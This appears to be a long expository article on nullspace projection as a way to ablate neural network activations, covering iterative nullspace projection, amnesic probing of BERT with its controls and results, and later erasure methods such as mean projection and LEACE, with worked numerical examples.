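# Nullspace projection as a way to ablate neural network activations, and its side effects

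## What it means to project a direction out of a network's activations

Nullspace projection is a linear operation that removes a vector's components along chosen directions and leaves its components perpendicular to them unchanged. Researchers who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs use it as a form of ablation. They remove something from the network's internal state, let the computation continue, and see what changes. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used it to remove gender information from representations of text, mainly to make classification fairer. Later work used it to test what information a language model relies on. If removing the directions that carry some information changes the model's behaviour, the model presumably used that information.

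Projecting a direction out of an activation vector is elementary algebra, but the effect on the network's later computation is much less clear, and the side effects can be large enough to invalidate the test.

### Activations, directions and probes

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position each layer computes a vector of numbers, an activation, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. "Reading" here means multiplying the stream by a weight matrix,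 and "writing" means adding the output of another matrix multiplication back in:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output of layer ℓ) + (MLP output of layer ℓ)

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. The residual stream at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Each addition stays until a later layer cancels it.

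Individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning, because if you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for information in directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reviews older ablation work that gives another reason to study directions. Early experimenters switched off individual units, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions, but the effects were hard to interpret because a network spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for several concepts.

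The search for directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) formulate its strong version: an activation is approximately a sum h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction that represents a concept and each α is the strength of that concept in the current input. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. Projection removes only the components of an activation along fixed directions, so these limits apply to it too.

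Experimenters usually find a direction by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts some property from activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. For a property with two values, the probe has one weight vector w, and the sign of the dot product w·h plus a constant decides the class, where h is the activation. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Ablation is meant to test whether the network uses the information.

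### Removing one direction

Let u be a direction of length one and h an activation. The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u, and the ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The result has no component along u, since h'·u = h·u − (h·u)(u·u) = 0. In matrix form, h' = Ph, where P = I − uuᵀ and I is the identity matrix. The vector h' is the closest to h of all vectors with no component along u, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues describe the orthogonal projection as the least harmful way to remove what a given probe detects. They also prove that the projection changes the distance between any two activations x and y by at most |x·u − y·u|, so two activations with equal components along u stay the same distance apart.

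A small example shows what the bound leaves open. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5). Then h·u = 3 + 4 = 7, the part to subtract is 7u = (4.2, 5.6), and

h' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The projection shortens the vector from 7.07 to 1 and changes the second coordinate from 5 to −0.6, an unintended change of sign. The remainder (0.8, −0.6) was already part of h, but the much larger component along u masked it. Any later computation that depends on whether the second coordinate is positive will now go the other way. The example is extreme because nearly all of h lay along u. In a space of several thousand dimensions, one direction usually holds a small share of an activation's length, so removing it disturbs the activation less. However, a network's activations are large along some directions on every input.

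### Removing several directions at once

One direction is often too few. Suppose that the experimenter wants to remove k directions and writes them as the columns of a matrix V. The formula becomes

h' = (I − VV⁺)h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, the matrix that finds the combination of V's columns closest to a given vector. VV⁺h is then the part of h that lies in the span of the columns, meaning the set of all their combinations, and the formula subtracts that part whole.

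The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary, and its nullspace is the set of vectors it sends to zero. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and V has ten independent columns, then I − VV⁺ has rank 4,086, and its nullspace is the ten-dimensional span of V's columns. The map removes the component of h in that span, and later layers cannot recover it from h' alone.

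When the columns are perpendicular and of length one, V⁺ is simply the transpose Vᵀ, and the joint formula gives the same result as removing the directions one after another. Otherwise it does not. Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which lie 60 degrees apart, and h = (1, 1). Removing v₁ leaves (0, 1). This vector has a component of 0.866 along v₂, and removing that leaves

(0, 1) − 0.866 × (0.5, 0.866) = (−0.43, 0.25)

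The component along v₂ is now zero, but the component along v₁ is −0.43 because v₂ points partly along v₁, so subtracting a multiple of v₂ changes the component that the earlier step had set to zero. The opposite order leaves nothing along v₁ and −0.16 along v₂. Measuring both components on the original h and subtracting them together also fails. That gives (−0.68, −0.18), with −0.68 along v₁ and −0.5 along v₂, because the part that the two directions share is subtracted twice. The pseudoinverse avoids this double counting. It assigns h the coordinates 0.42 on v₁ and 1.15 on v₂. The corresponding vectors add up to exactly (1, 1), so subtracting both leaves the zero vector, as it must in a plane spanned by v₁ and v₂.

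Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a product of projection matrices is not always a projection. Applying a projection a second time changes nothing, but a second round of "remove v₁, then v₂" would shrink (−0.43, 0.25) further, to (−0.11, 0.06). They prove that the product is a projection when the directions are perpendicular, and that their own probes come out perpendicular under certain training conditions. Their code still recomputes the joint projection from all the probe directions in each round, because repeated multiplication accumulates numerical error.

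Directions that come from other sources are rarely perpendicular. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, each word or word-piece in the vocabulary has its own direction. There are more of these directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The researchers therefore use the pseudoinverse to compute the two concepts' coordinates when they swap one concept for another. For the same reason, an ablation has to remove several such directions jointly to leave zero projection onto each of them.

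### The projection's nullspace and the network's

The nullspace in "nullspace projection" is that of a matrix the experimenter picks. Ravfogel and colleagues use the weight matrix W of a probe and project activations onto its nullspace, N(W) = {x : Wx = 0}, which contains every vector to which the probe's weights give a score of zero. The projection sends the complementary directions, the span of the probe's weight vectors (the row space of W), to zero. This row space is therefore the nullspace *of the projection*, and it contains the directions the probe uses to predict the property.

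The network's own weight matrices also have nullspaces, which the experimenter doesn't choose. An attention head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream may have thousands. A 128-dimensional head reads a 4,096-dimensional stream through three matrices of rank 128 at most, so at least 3,712 dimensions lie in the nullspace of all three. Changing the activation along those dimensions doesn't change what the head computes from it. *Talking Heads* found that in two language models, earlier layers write features into low-rank subspaces and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has just three dimensions. By contrast, an MLP usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so its input matrix need not have any nullspace beyond the zero vector.

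In 2017, Xu and colleagues proposed a privacy method called "nullspace cleaning", which Ravfogel and colleagues contrast with their own nullspace projection. Nullspace cleaning removes a subspace that includes the nullspace of the *main-task* classifier, to strip out private information that this classifier ignores while barely affecting its accuracy. If the classifier uses a person's gender, the gender information stays. Nullspace projection removes the gender directions whether or not the classifier uses them. An interpretability researcher wants to know whether this removal affects the network's output. If the probe's directions lie in the nullspace of everything that reads the stream afterwards, it should have no effect, because no later part of the network uses the property, even though the activations encode it.

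Most transformers complicate this picture by normalising the stream before a layer reads it, which among other things rescales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out for simplicity, because most of the rescaling can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a factor that varies from input to input. But an ablation changes that factor. In the example above, the surviving component (0.8, −0.6) is about a seventh as long as h, and after the projection it is the whole vector. Rescaling both vectors to the same length makes that component about seven times as large as it would be without the ablation. A layer whose weights ignore u would therefore still receive a different input.

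### Editing the run or editing the weights

An experimenter can apply the projection while the network runs by using hooks, pieces of code that intercept an activation and replace it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses hooks to project a direction out of the residual stream at three points in every block, so that the model cannot write to that direction anywhere.

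One can also build the projection into the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the stream, replacing it with PW = W − u(uᵀW) removes the component along u from its output. Because the stream is a sum of such outputs, applying this edit to every writing matrix, the token embeddings and any constant terms keeps the stream free of any component along u, and the edited model is equivalent to one with hooks at every point. Some architectures normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, which breaks the equivalence. The edit subtracts a rank-one matrix from each weight matrix. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses low-rank weight edits and distinguishes them from zeroing in activation space. The two methods differ when applied at only one place. A hook at layer 20 deletes everything the first twenty layers have accumulated along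 u, whereas an edit to one matrix in layer 20 deletes only that matrix's contribution.

Hooks are also more flexible. They can act at one layer or one token position, and the directions they remove can vary with the input, which is impossible with fixed weights. The Claude study, for example, removes the ten vocabulary directions that are most active at each position. But a hook at a single layer doesn't stop later layers from writing the same information back into the stream, for instance by copying it from another token position that the hook left alone.

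A drawback of intervening everywhere is that it also changes what happens before the moment of interest. In the capitulation experiment, which uses multi-turn conversations, the ablation altered the model's answers to the opening question as well as its later behaviour. The researchers therefore compared only questions that the model got right both with and without the ablation.

### The inference and its premises

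Experimenters want to draw a causal conclusion, inferring whether the model needed the information from whether the output changed when it was removed. Millière and Buckner connect this to the interventionist account of causation in the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. They liken the projection to an intervention that cuts a variable's links to the system and leaves the other mechanisms intact. A real projection approaches this ideal only if it removes the information and little else, and the later layers still work normally on what remains.

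Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that interpreting an ablation, whether accuracy drops sharply or barely at all, depends on the projection having removed the target property from the layer. A probe finds one direction that separates the classes, but other directions may carry the same property, or the network may encode it in a nonlinear form that no linear probe detects. Because one projection is rarely enough, Ravfogel and colleagues' full method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly fits a new probe and projects out its direction until no linear probe succeeds. If a usable copy of the property survives, an unchanged output doesn't show whether the model needed it.

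Removing a direction also removes any part of other features that lies along it. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode more features than they have dimensions, in which case the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. If an activation consists of one unit of v₂ from the example above, removing v₁ lowers the reading along v₂ from 1 to 0.75. For two directions with a dot product of 0.1, the loss is only 1%, but a single projection affects every feature that overlaps with the target, and the losses add up when dozens of directions are removed. Correlation in the training data does similar harm, since a probe for one property may settle on a direction that partly tracks another.

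Which changes count as damage is not always clear. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender directions from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "couch" remained "sofa", but that of "Robert" changed from "Richard" to "Pattinson". This could count as a success, since "Richard" was close partly because both names are male. But the projection may also have removed information that a model needs to recognise "Robert" as a first name.

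The remaining premise concerns the downstream layers, which learned to process the activations that training produced. If both coordinates are normally large and positive, a vector like (0.8, −0.6) may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything these layers receive on ordinary inputs. The output can then change because the layers malfunction, regardless of what the deleted direction meant. Experimenters check for this by testing whether a meaningless disturbance has the same effect. In the capitulation study, the researchers also ablate a direction that had failed their earlier validation, reasoning that if this too changed the behaviour, the ablation must be perturbing the model in some generic way. This control is less informative when the two ablations differ in size. If activations are small along the rejected direction, removing it disturbs the network little, so finding no effect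 proves little. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies ablation in a vision model, addresses this with a baseline that estimates how much of the effect any perturbation of equal size at the same place would have caused.

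## Amnesic probing: removing grammatical information from BERT

### How iterative nullspace projection works

Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to stop classifiers from using protected attributes such as gender or race. For instance, a network that predicts people's professions from their biographies may encode each person's gender, and this may influence the prediction. Earlier methods removed a few directions that researchers had picked by hand, such as the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". INLP learns the directions from labelled examples instead. The aim is to make the attribute "linearly guarded", meaning that no linear classifier can predict it from the activations more accurately than always guessing the most common class.

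The algorithm alternates between training and projecting:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W₁, to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of W₁.
3. Train a new classifier, W₂, on the projected activations. It can only use directions that W₁ left behind.
4. Project the original activations onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, which contains the vectors that both classifiers score as zero.
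5. Continue with W₃, W₄ and so on until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

To find the intersection in step 4, let Rᵢ be the projection onto the row space of Wᵢ, and let S = R₁ + … + Rₙ. For any vector x, xᵀSx = |R₁x|² + … + |Rₙx|². This sum is zero only if every term is zero, so the nullspace of S is the intersection of the classifiers' nullspaces. The final projection is P = I − SS⁺.

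With two classes, each round removes one direction. A classifier for k classes has k weight vectors, so each round can remove up to k directions. For an attribute with many classes, a few rounds can therefore remove a large part of the space.

After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated and female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The learned directions worked better than hand-picked ones. The linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man".

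To make classification fairer, Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on the projected activations. They used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT activations of biographies. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly predicted men's and women's professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

Projection reduced accuracy more when the removed attribute correlated with the task. In an experiment on tweet sentiment, removing information about the author's race barely changed accuracy (76% to 75%) when race and sentiment were unrelated. When Black authors had written 80% of the positive tweets, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss was intended, because the classifier had been using race to predict sentiment, but the projection probably also removed some information about sentiment.

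A moderate loss of this kind may be acceptable to someone building a fairer classifier, and retraining can repair part of it. But researchers studying what the original network relied on can mistake the loss for evidence, and retraining would change the network they are studying.

### The question about BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP for this second purpose on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. Linear probes could recover much grammatical information from BERT's activations, but this didn't show whether BERT used that information to predict words. Amnesic probing removes a grammatical property from an activation, passes the result through the unchanged rest of the network, and measures how the predictions change. The experiment became a template for later ablation studies.

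The researchers tested six properties. Two were part-of-speech labels, one with 12 coarse classes such as noun and verb, the other with 45 finer ones. The third was the dependency label, which has 41 values and describes a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being its subject or object. The fourth was the named-entity label, which marks names of things such as people and places. The last two were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

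In the main experiment, they removed each property from BERT's final layer, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues explained that this layer suits INLP because INLP removes only linear information, and the final layer's activation is only multiplied by a matrix to produce a score for every word in the vocabulary. Any nonlinear trace of the property would therefore be of little use there.

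The experiment had two settings. In the unmasked setting, the input contains the word that BERT has to predict, so the task is close to copying, and BERT gets 94.12% of the words right. Most probing studies use activations from unmasked inputs. In the masked setting, a placeholder replaces the word and BERT has to infer it from the context, as in its original training, and accuracy is 56.98%.

Besides accuracy, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between BERT's predictions before and after the removal. If p(w) is the probability of word w before and q(w) its probability afterwards, the divergence is

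D_KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that BERT gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and that the removal changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. BERT still predicts "cat", so its accuracy stays the same, but the divergence is 0.9 ln(1.5) + 0.1 ln(0.25) ≈ 0.23.

### Two controls

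Deleting hundreds of dimensions will probably harm a network, whatever those dimensions encode, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each ablation with an equal number of random directions. Much greater damage from INLP would show that the directions it found matter more to word prediction than arbitrary ones. If the random removal does as much damage as INLP, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

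This control removes as many directions as INLP, but INLP may disturb the activations more because it searches for directions along which the activations of different classes differ.

Researchers still use random directions as a control, and the results can overturn a plausible conclusion. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) impaired language models and tested whether each impairment acted through a particular direction. In one set of nine impairments, removing the suspected direction after every block undid all nine. But for eight of the nine, removing at least one of the three random directions tried for that impairment also undid it.

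The second control in the BERT study tests whether the projection removed more than the intended property. After the ablation, the researchers gave the network the correct ("gold") label as an additional vector of 32 numbers. They trained these vectors and the output layer on word prediction and left the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to normal, losing the property is enough to explain the earlier drop. Otherwise, the projection must have removed something that the label cannot replace.

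Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the projection may have removed unrelated information and the label may merely help the network make up for the loss. They also don't report retraining the output layer without the label, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from retraining alone. Adding the labels to intact activations raised accuracy by three to four points, so full recovery in the unmasked setting would mean about 97% or 98%, not 94%.

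### Coarse part of speech and dependency compared

The table gives the results for the unmasked setting in percent, except for the KL divergence. The baseline for word prediction is 94.12% in the first three rows and 94.00% in the others, which use a different dataset.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, INLP | Word accuracy, gold label restored | KL divergence, random / INLP |
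|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 | 8.11 / 8.53 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 | 4.61 / 7.63 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 | 0.36 / 3.21 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 | 0.08 / 1.24 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
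| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

The result for coarse part of speech is the easiest to interpret. Removing 264 random directions, about a third of the space, lowers BERT's accuracy by less than five points, so the output layer evidently still works after a loss of that size. Removing the same number of INLP directions lowers accuracy by 32 points. The difference must come from which directions were removed, and restoring the label returns accuracy to roughly its original level. The pattern is the same in the masked setting, where random removal lowers accuracy from 56.98% to 54.55% and INLP lowers it to 33.28%.

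Almost none of the larger fall for dependency labels, from 94.12% to 7.05%, is informative. The control, which removes 738 random directions, leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions and lowers accuracy to 12.31%. Random removal thus accounts for about 82 of the 87 points lost with INLP, and at that level BERT has very little accuracy left to lose. The scores could have been much the same whether BERT relied on dependency labels heavily or not at all. Providing the gold label doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it brings accuracy back only to 73.78%.

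In the masked setting, the comparison with random removal is uninformative. INLP nominally removed 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of the space. Because 820 random directions span the whole space, projecting them out turns every activation into the zero vector, and BERT then makes the same prediction for every word. INLP and random removal gave identical scores, an accuracy of 4.67% and a divergence of 7.77, so INLP had evidently deleted everything too. Restoring the gold label raised accuracy to 20.46%, which is how often the retrained output layer could predict the word from the dependency label alone.

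Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency, part of speech and named entities are all important for word prediction. Their data don't support this for dependency. The evidence for fine-grained part of speech is mixed, because the random control also badly damages prediction. The 44-point gap between INLP and random removal reversed when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), though the result for coarse-grained part of speech held.

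### Which words BERT got wrong

In the masked setting, removing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 82.29% to 16.64%. Removing random directions instead left these accuracies at 72.94% and 83.53%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%, and removing random directions produced about half of that drop.

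This difference makes sense if BERT uses part of speech to narrow down the candidates. English has few determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves far fewer options than knowing that it is a noun.

After the removal, BERT often predicted a word that was the wrong part of speech. In the sentences the researchers inspected, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". They also ran a part-of-speech tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of these predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 after it. General damage to the activations would not obviously produce so many errors of this kind.

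Another possible explanation is that INLP removes information about particular words as well as about grammatical classes. A few words make up most of the determiners, so a probe that recognises determiners may largely be recognising "the" and "a". In an additional experiment, Elazar and colleagues gave words arbitrary, meaningless labels, trained probes to predict these labels, and removed the probes' directions. Accuracy fell faster than with random directions but more slowly than with the real grammatical properties. They rejected this as a control because such probes inevitably learn the identities of words, which BERT needs for its task. But the result suggests that erasing word identities could explain part of the gap between INLP and random removal, though probably not all of it.

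### Probe accuracy and behavioural effect

Probes detected phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing the most common class. Yet removing that information from the final layer slightly improved word prediction in the unmasked setting and reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 points in the masked setting. A property can therefore be easy to read from an activation without affecting what the network does next. The researchers suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the final one.

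They also compared all six properties and found almost no relationship between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). This doesn't show that the two are unrelated, and it is weaker evidence than the example of phrase boundaries. With six data points, even a fairly strong correlation would not be statistically significant. The result also depends on how one scores the probes. A probe for named entities gets 93.53% right, but always answering with the most common label gets 86.09%. If one ranks the properties in the table by how far the probe beats that baseline, the rank correlation with the loss of accuracy rises to 0.77. This figure is also hard to interpret, because removing a property with more classes meant removing more directions.

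### Removing a property from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also applied the projection at earlier layers and ran the remaining layers on the result. A study by Tenney and colleagues had concluded that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers, because probes could read it there. In the unmasked setting, however, removing coarse part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered word accuracy by 41 points. In the masked setting, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered most, along with layer 12. The two studies used BERT models of different sizes, and Tenney and colleagues measured where a property is readable, while Elazar and colleagues measured where removing it changes the output.

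These experiments are harder to interpret than the one at the final layer, because later layers may restore the property, either from nonlinear traces or from BERT's special tokens, which the projection left untouched. The researchers checked for recovery by training new probes on the later layers. In the unmasked setting, removing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers was mostly temporary, and the accuracy of later probes fell by only 6 to 13 points. In the masked setting, removing it from layer 2 had a lasting effect. Later probes reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, close to the 31.76% from always guessing the most common class. In some layers of the unmasked model, removing a property even improved word prediction, which the study doesn't explain.

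### When the probe learns the wrong direction

Elazar and colleagues give two goals for an intervention of this kind: completeness, which means removing the property entirely, and selectivity, which means leaving everything else intact. They warn that INLP only approximates both, because it removes only linear information and its classifiers may rely on any feature that correlates with the labels. They also doubt whether BERT represents a property like part of speech separately from other properties. They decline to rank the properties by importance because INLP removes a different number of directions for each one.

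Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features that are merely correlated with a property, even when the property's own features already allow perfect accuracy. Probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, will use a correlated feature if it helps separate those examples.

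A small example shows how this can mislead an amnesic experiment. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, profession and gender, and that the network predicts a person's profession from the sign of the first coordinate and ignores the second. Because the two correlate in the training data, the gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Take two people with the same profession and different genders, at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the probe's direction gives

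(1, 3) → (−0.8, 0.6)
(1, −3) → (2.08, −1.56)

The network now gets the first person's profession wrong, so its accuracy falls. An experimenter would conclude that the network had been using gender, although it had ignored gender until the projection mixed the two coordinates.

Neither control would reliably expose this mistake. Removing a random direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions would hardly affect the profession coordinate, so it would look harmless by comparison. Restoring the gold label would also appear to confirm the conclusion, because a retrained output layer that is given each person's gender can subtract gender's contribution from the mixed coordinate and recover the profession exactly.

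Kumar and colleagues found such damage on four datasets, including one on contradiction between sentences and one on the sentiment of tweets. INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the task and the property grew, until the classifier was only guessing. When they started from a classifier that did not use the property, INLP either made it less accurate or caused it to start using the property. Part of speech correlates strongly with word identity, which BERT has to predict, so the coarse result may also partly reflect lost task information. The pattern of errors makes it likely that BERT uses part of speech, but the 28-point gap to the random control does not cleanly measure how much.

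*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) avoids part of the difficulty by choosing a task that BERT cannot solve without the property. The right verb form after "the keys to the cabinet" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. If BERT still solves this task after the removal, the experimenters know that they removed an encoding BERT doesn't rely on, and that the one it does rely on is still there. Word prediction in general doesn't support this inference, because BERT might do well at it without ever using the property.

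## The BERT experiment repeated with more precise erasure

The original result for dependency labels was nearly uninformative because INLP had removed so many directions. Two later methods, mean projection and LEACE, need to remove at most one direction per class, or 41 for dependency labels. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment with both methods, which made the effects of removing each property much easier to interpret.

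### Why INLP removes so much

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) argues that INLP chooses its directions badly, which increases the number of rounds it needs. INLP often trains a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin, so examples deep inside a class don't affect its boundary. Projecting out the resulting direction ensures that no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but most examples of the two classes may still lie apart, so INLP needs another round. On the GloVe word vectors, INLP took 14 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words to 50.5%.

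Later rounds of INLP do damage that has little to do with the property being removed. Once probes do little better than chance, the next probe mostly fits noise in the training sample. Haghighatkhah and colleagues demonstrated this with SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. After 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender, the correlation between these ratings and the distances between word vectors had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. The improvement came mainly from having fewer dimensions. Most of it occurred between rounds 8 and 14, when the probes had already lost most of their accuracy. Replacing the last 27 rounds with random projections gave nearly the same correlation, 0.486 on average over 500 runs, and 35 random projections without any INLP gave 0.447.

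Kumar and colleagues proved that each round of INLP shortens the activations as long as the new probe finds a direction that earlier rounds have not removed, so enough rounds can delete everything. Stopping early can still cause side effects. In one of their synthetic tasks, they began with a classifier that ignored the concept to be erased and stopped INLP when the classifier's accuracy started to fall. By then, changing the concept in the input text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

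The losses are largest for properties with many classes. In the 2025 repetition, INLP used 779 directions for dependency, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech. The first count exceeds the 768 dimensions of the activations, so some of those directions must overlap. The counts are multiples of the number of classes (19 × 41, 17 × 45 and 20 × 12), which suggests that they add up the weight vectors from every round. The rank of the matrix of test activations is a better measure of the loss, because it counts the usable dimensions. INLP lowered it from 739 to about 110 when removing dependency, 122 for fine part of speech and 541 for coarse part of speech.

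### Mean projection

Mean projection (MP) uses class averages instead of repeatedly training probes. For two classes with mean activations μ₁ and μ₂, it projects out the single direction μ₁ − μ₂, which makes the two means equal. With n classes, projecting out n − 1 such differences is enough to make all the means equal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead compute one direction per class by subtracting the mean of all the other classes from the mean of that class.

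Every example contributes to a mean, including those far from the boundary that a support vector machine ignores. On the GloVe vectors, one projection lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, about as far as 14 rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the space less. Haghighatkhah and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words and found that MP changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43. For 22 given names, MP changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. More than half of MP's new neighbours were other given names, as one would hope after removing gender, while 46 of INLP's were not regularly spelled names.

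### The condition for defeating every linear probe

MP was a heuristic when Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed it, but Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) later proved in *LEACE* why it works. If every class has the same mean activation, a linear predictor b + Wx has the same average output for every class. Its outputs still vary within a class, but this variation can't lower the expected loss if the loss is convex, as the usual losses for training classifiers are. A predictor that always returns the average therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat a constant one under any convex loss, the class means must be equal.

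One can express the same condition as a covariance. Let Z be a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The covariance between the activation X and the entry for class j is

Cov(X, Zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)

where pⱼ is the share of examples in class j, μⱼ is the class mean and μ the overall mean. It is zero for every class exactly when all the means are equal. If Σ_XZ is the matrix of these covariances, an eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b turns it into PΣ_XZ. The eraser therefore defeats linear probes if and only if P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero.

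Many maps meet this condition, including one that turns every activation into the zero vector. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that minimises the mean squared change E|r(X) − X|². Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ. The formula subtracts the mean, whitens the result, isolates the part that covaries with the label, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from x. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other map of the form Px + b that removes the covariance with the label has a smaller mean squared change, whichever inner product one uses to measure length.

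Ravfogel and colleagues use an orthogonal projection, which moves each activation to the nearest vector with no component along the removed direction. But to hide a label from linear probes, an eraser only has to stop that component from covarying with the label, so it can set the component to a value predicted from the rest of the activation instead of zero. LEACE does this, which makes it an oblique projection. It moves each activation along the same directions as the orthogonal projection but to a different point.

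A case with two coordinates shows the difference. Let both have variance 1, and let the label z be +1 or −1 equally often. Measured as deviations from their means, the coordinates satisfy

first = 0.8 × second + 0.6z

where the second coordinate is independent of z. The two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, and only the first covaries with the label. P must therefore send the direction (1, 0) to zero, so the new first coordinate can depend only on the second. If it is a times the second, the mean squared change is

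E(first − a × second)² = 1 − 1.6a + a²

This is smallest at a = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. LEACE therefore sets the first coordinate to its mean plus 0.8 times the second coordinate's deviation from its own mean and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, which removes only the term 0.6z.

Suppose the means are 3 and 5. An activation of (4.4, 6) from the class z = +1 and one of (3.2, 6) from the class z = −1 both become (3.8, 6). Setting the first coordinate to its mean would turn both into (3, 6), which hides the label equally well but removes the coordinate's whole variance of 1.0. Basic MP projects the raw vector and gives (0, 6), which also removes the coordinate's mean. After either of these last two changes, the term 0.8 × second can still be recovered from the second coordinate, but a later layer with fixed weights that uses only the first coordinate would lose it.

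### LEACE in whole networks

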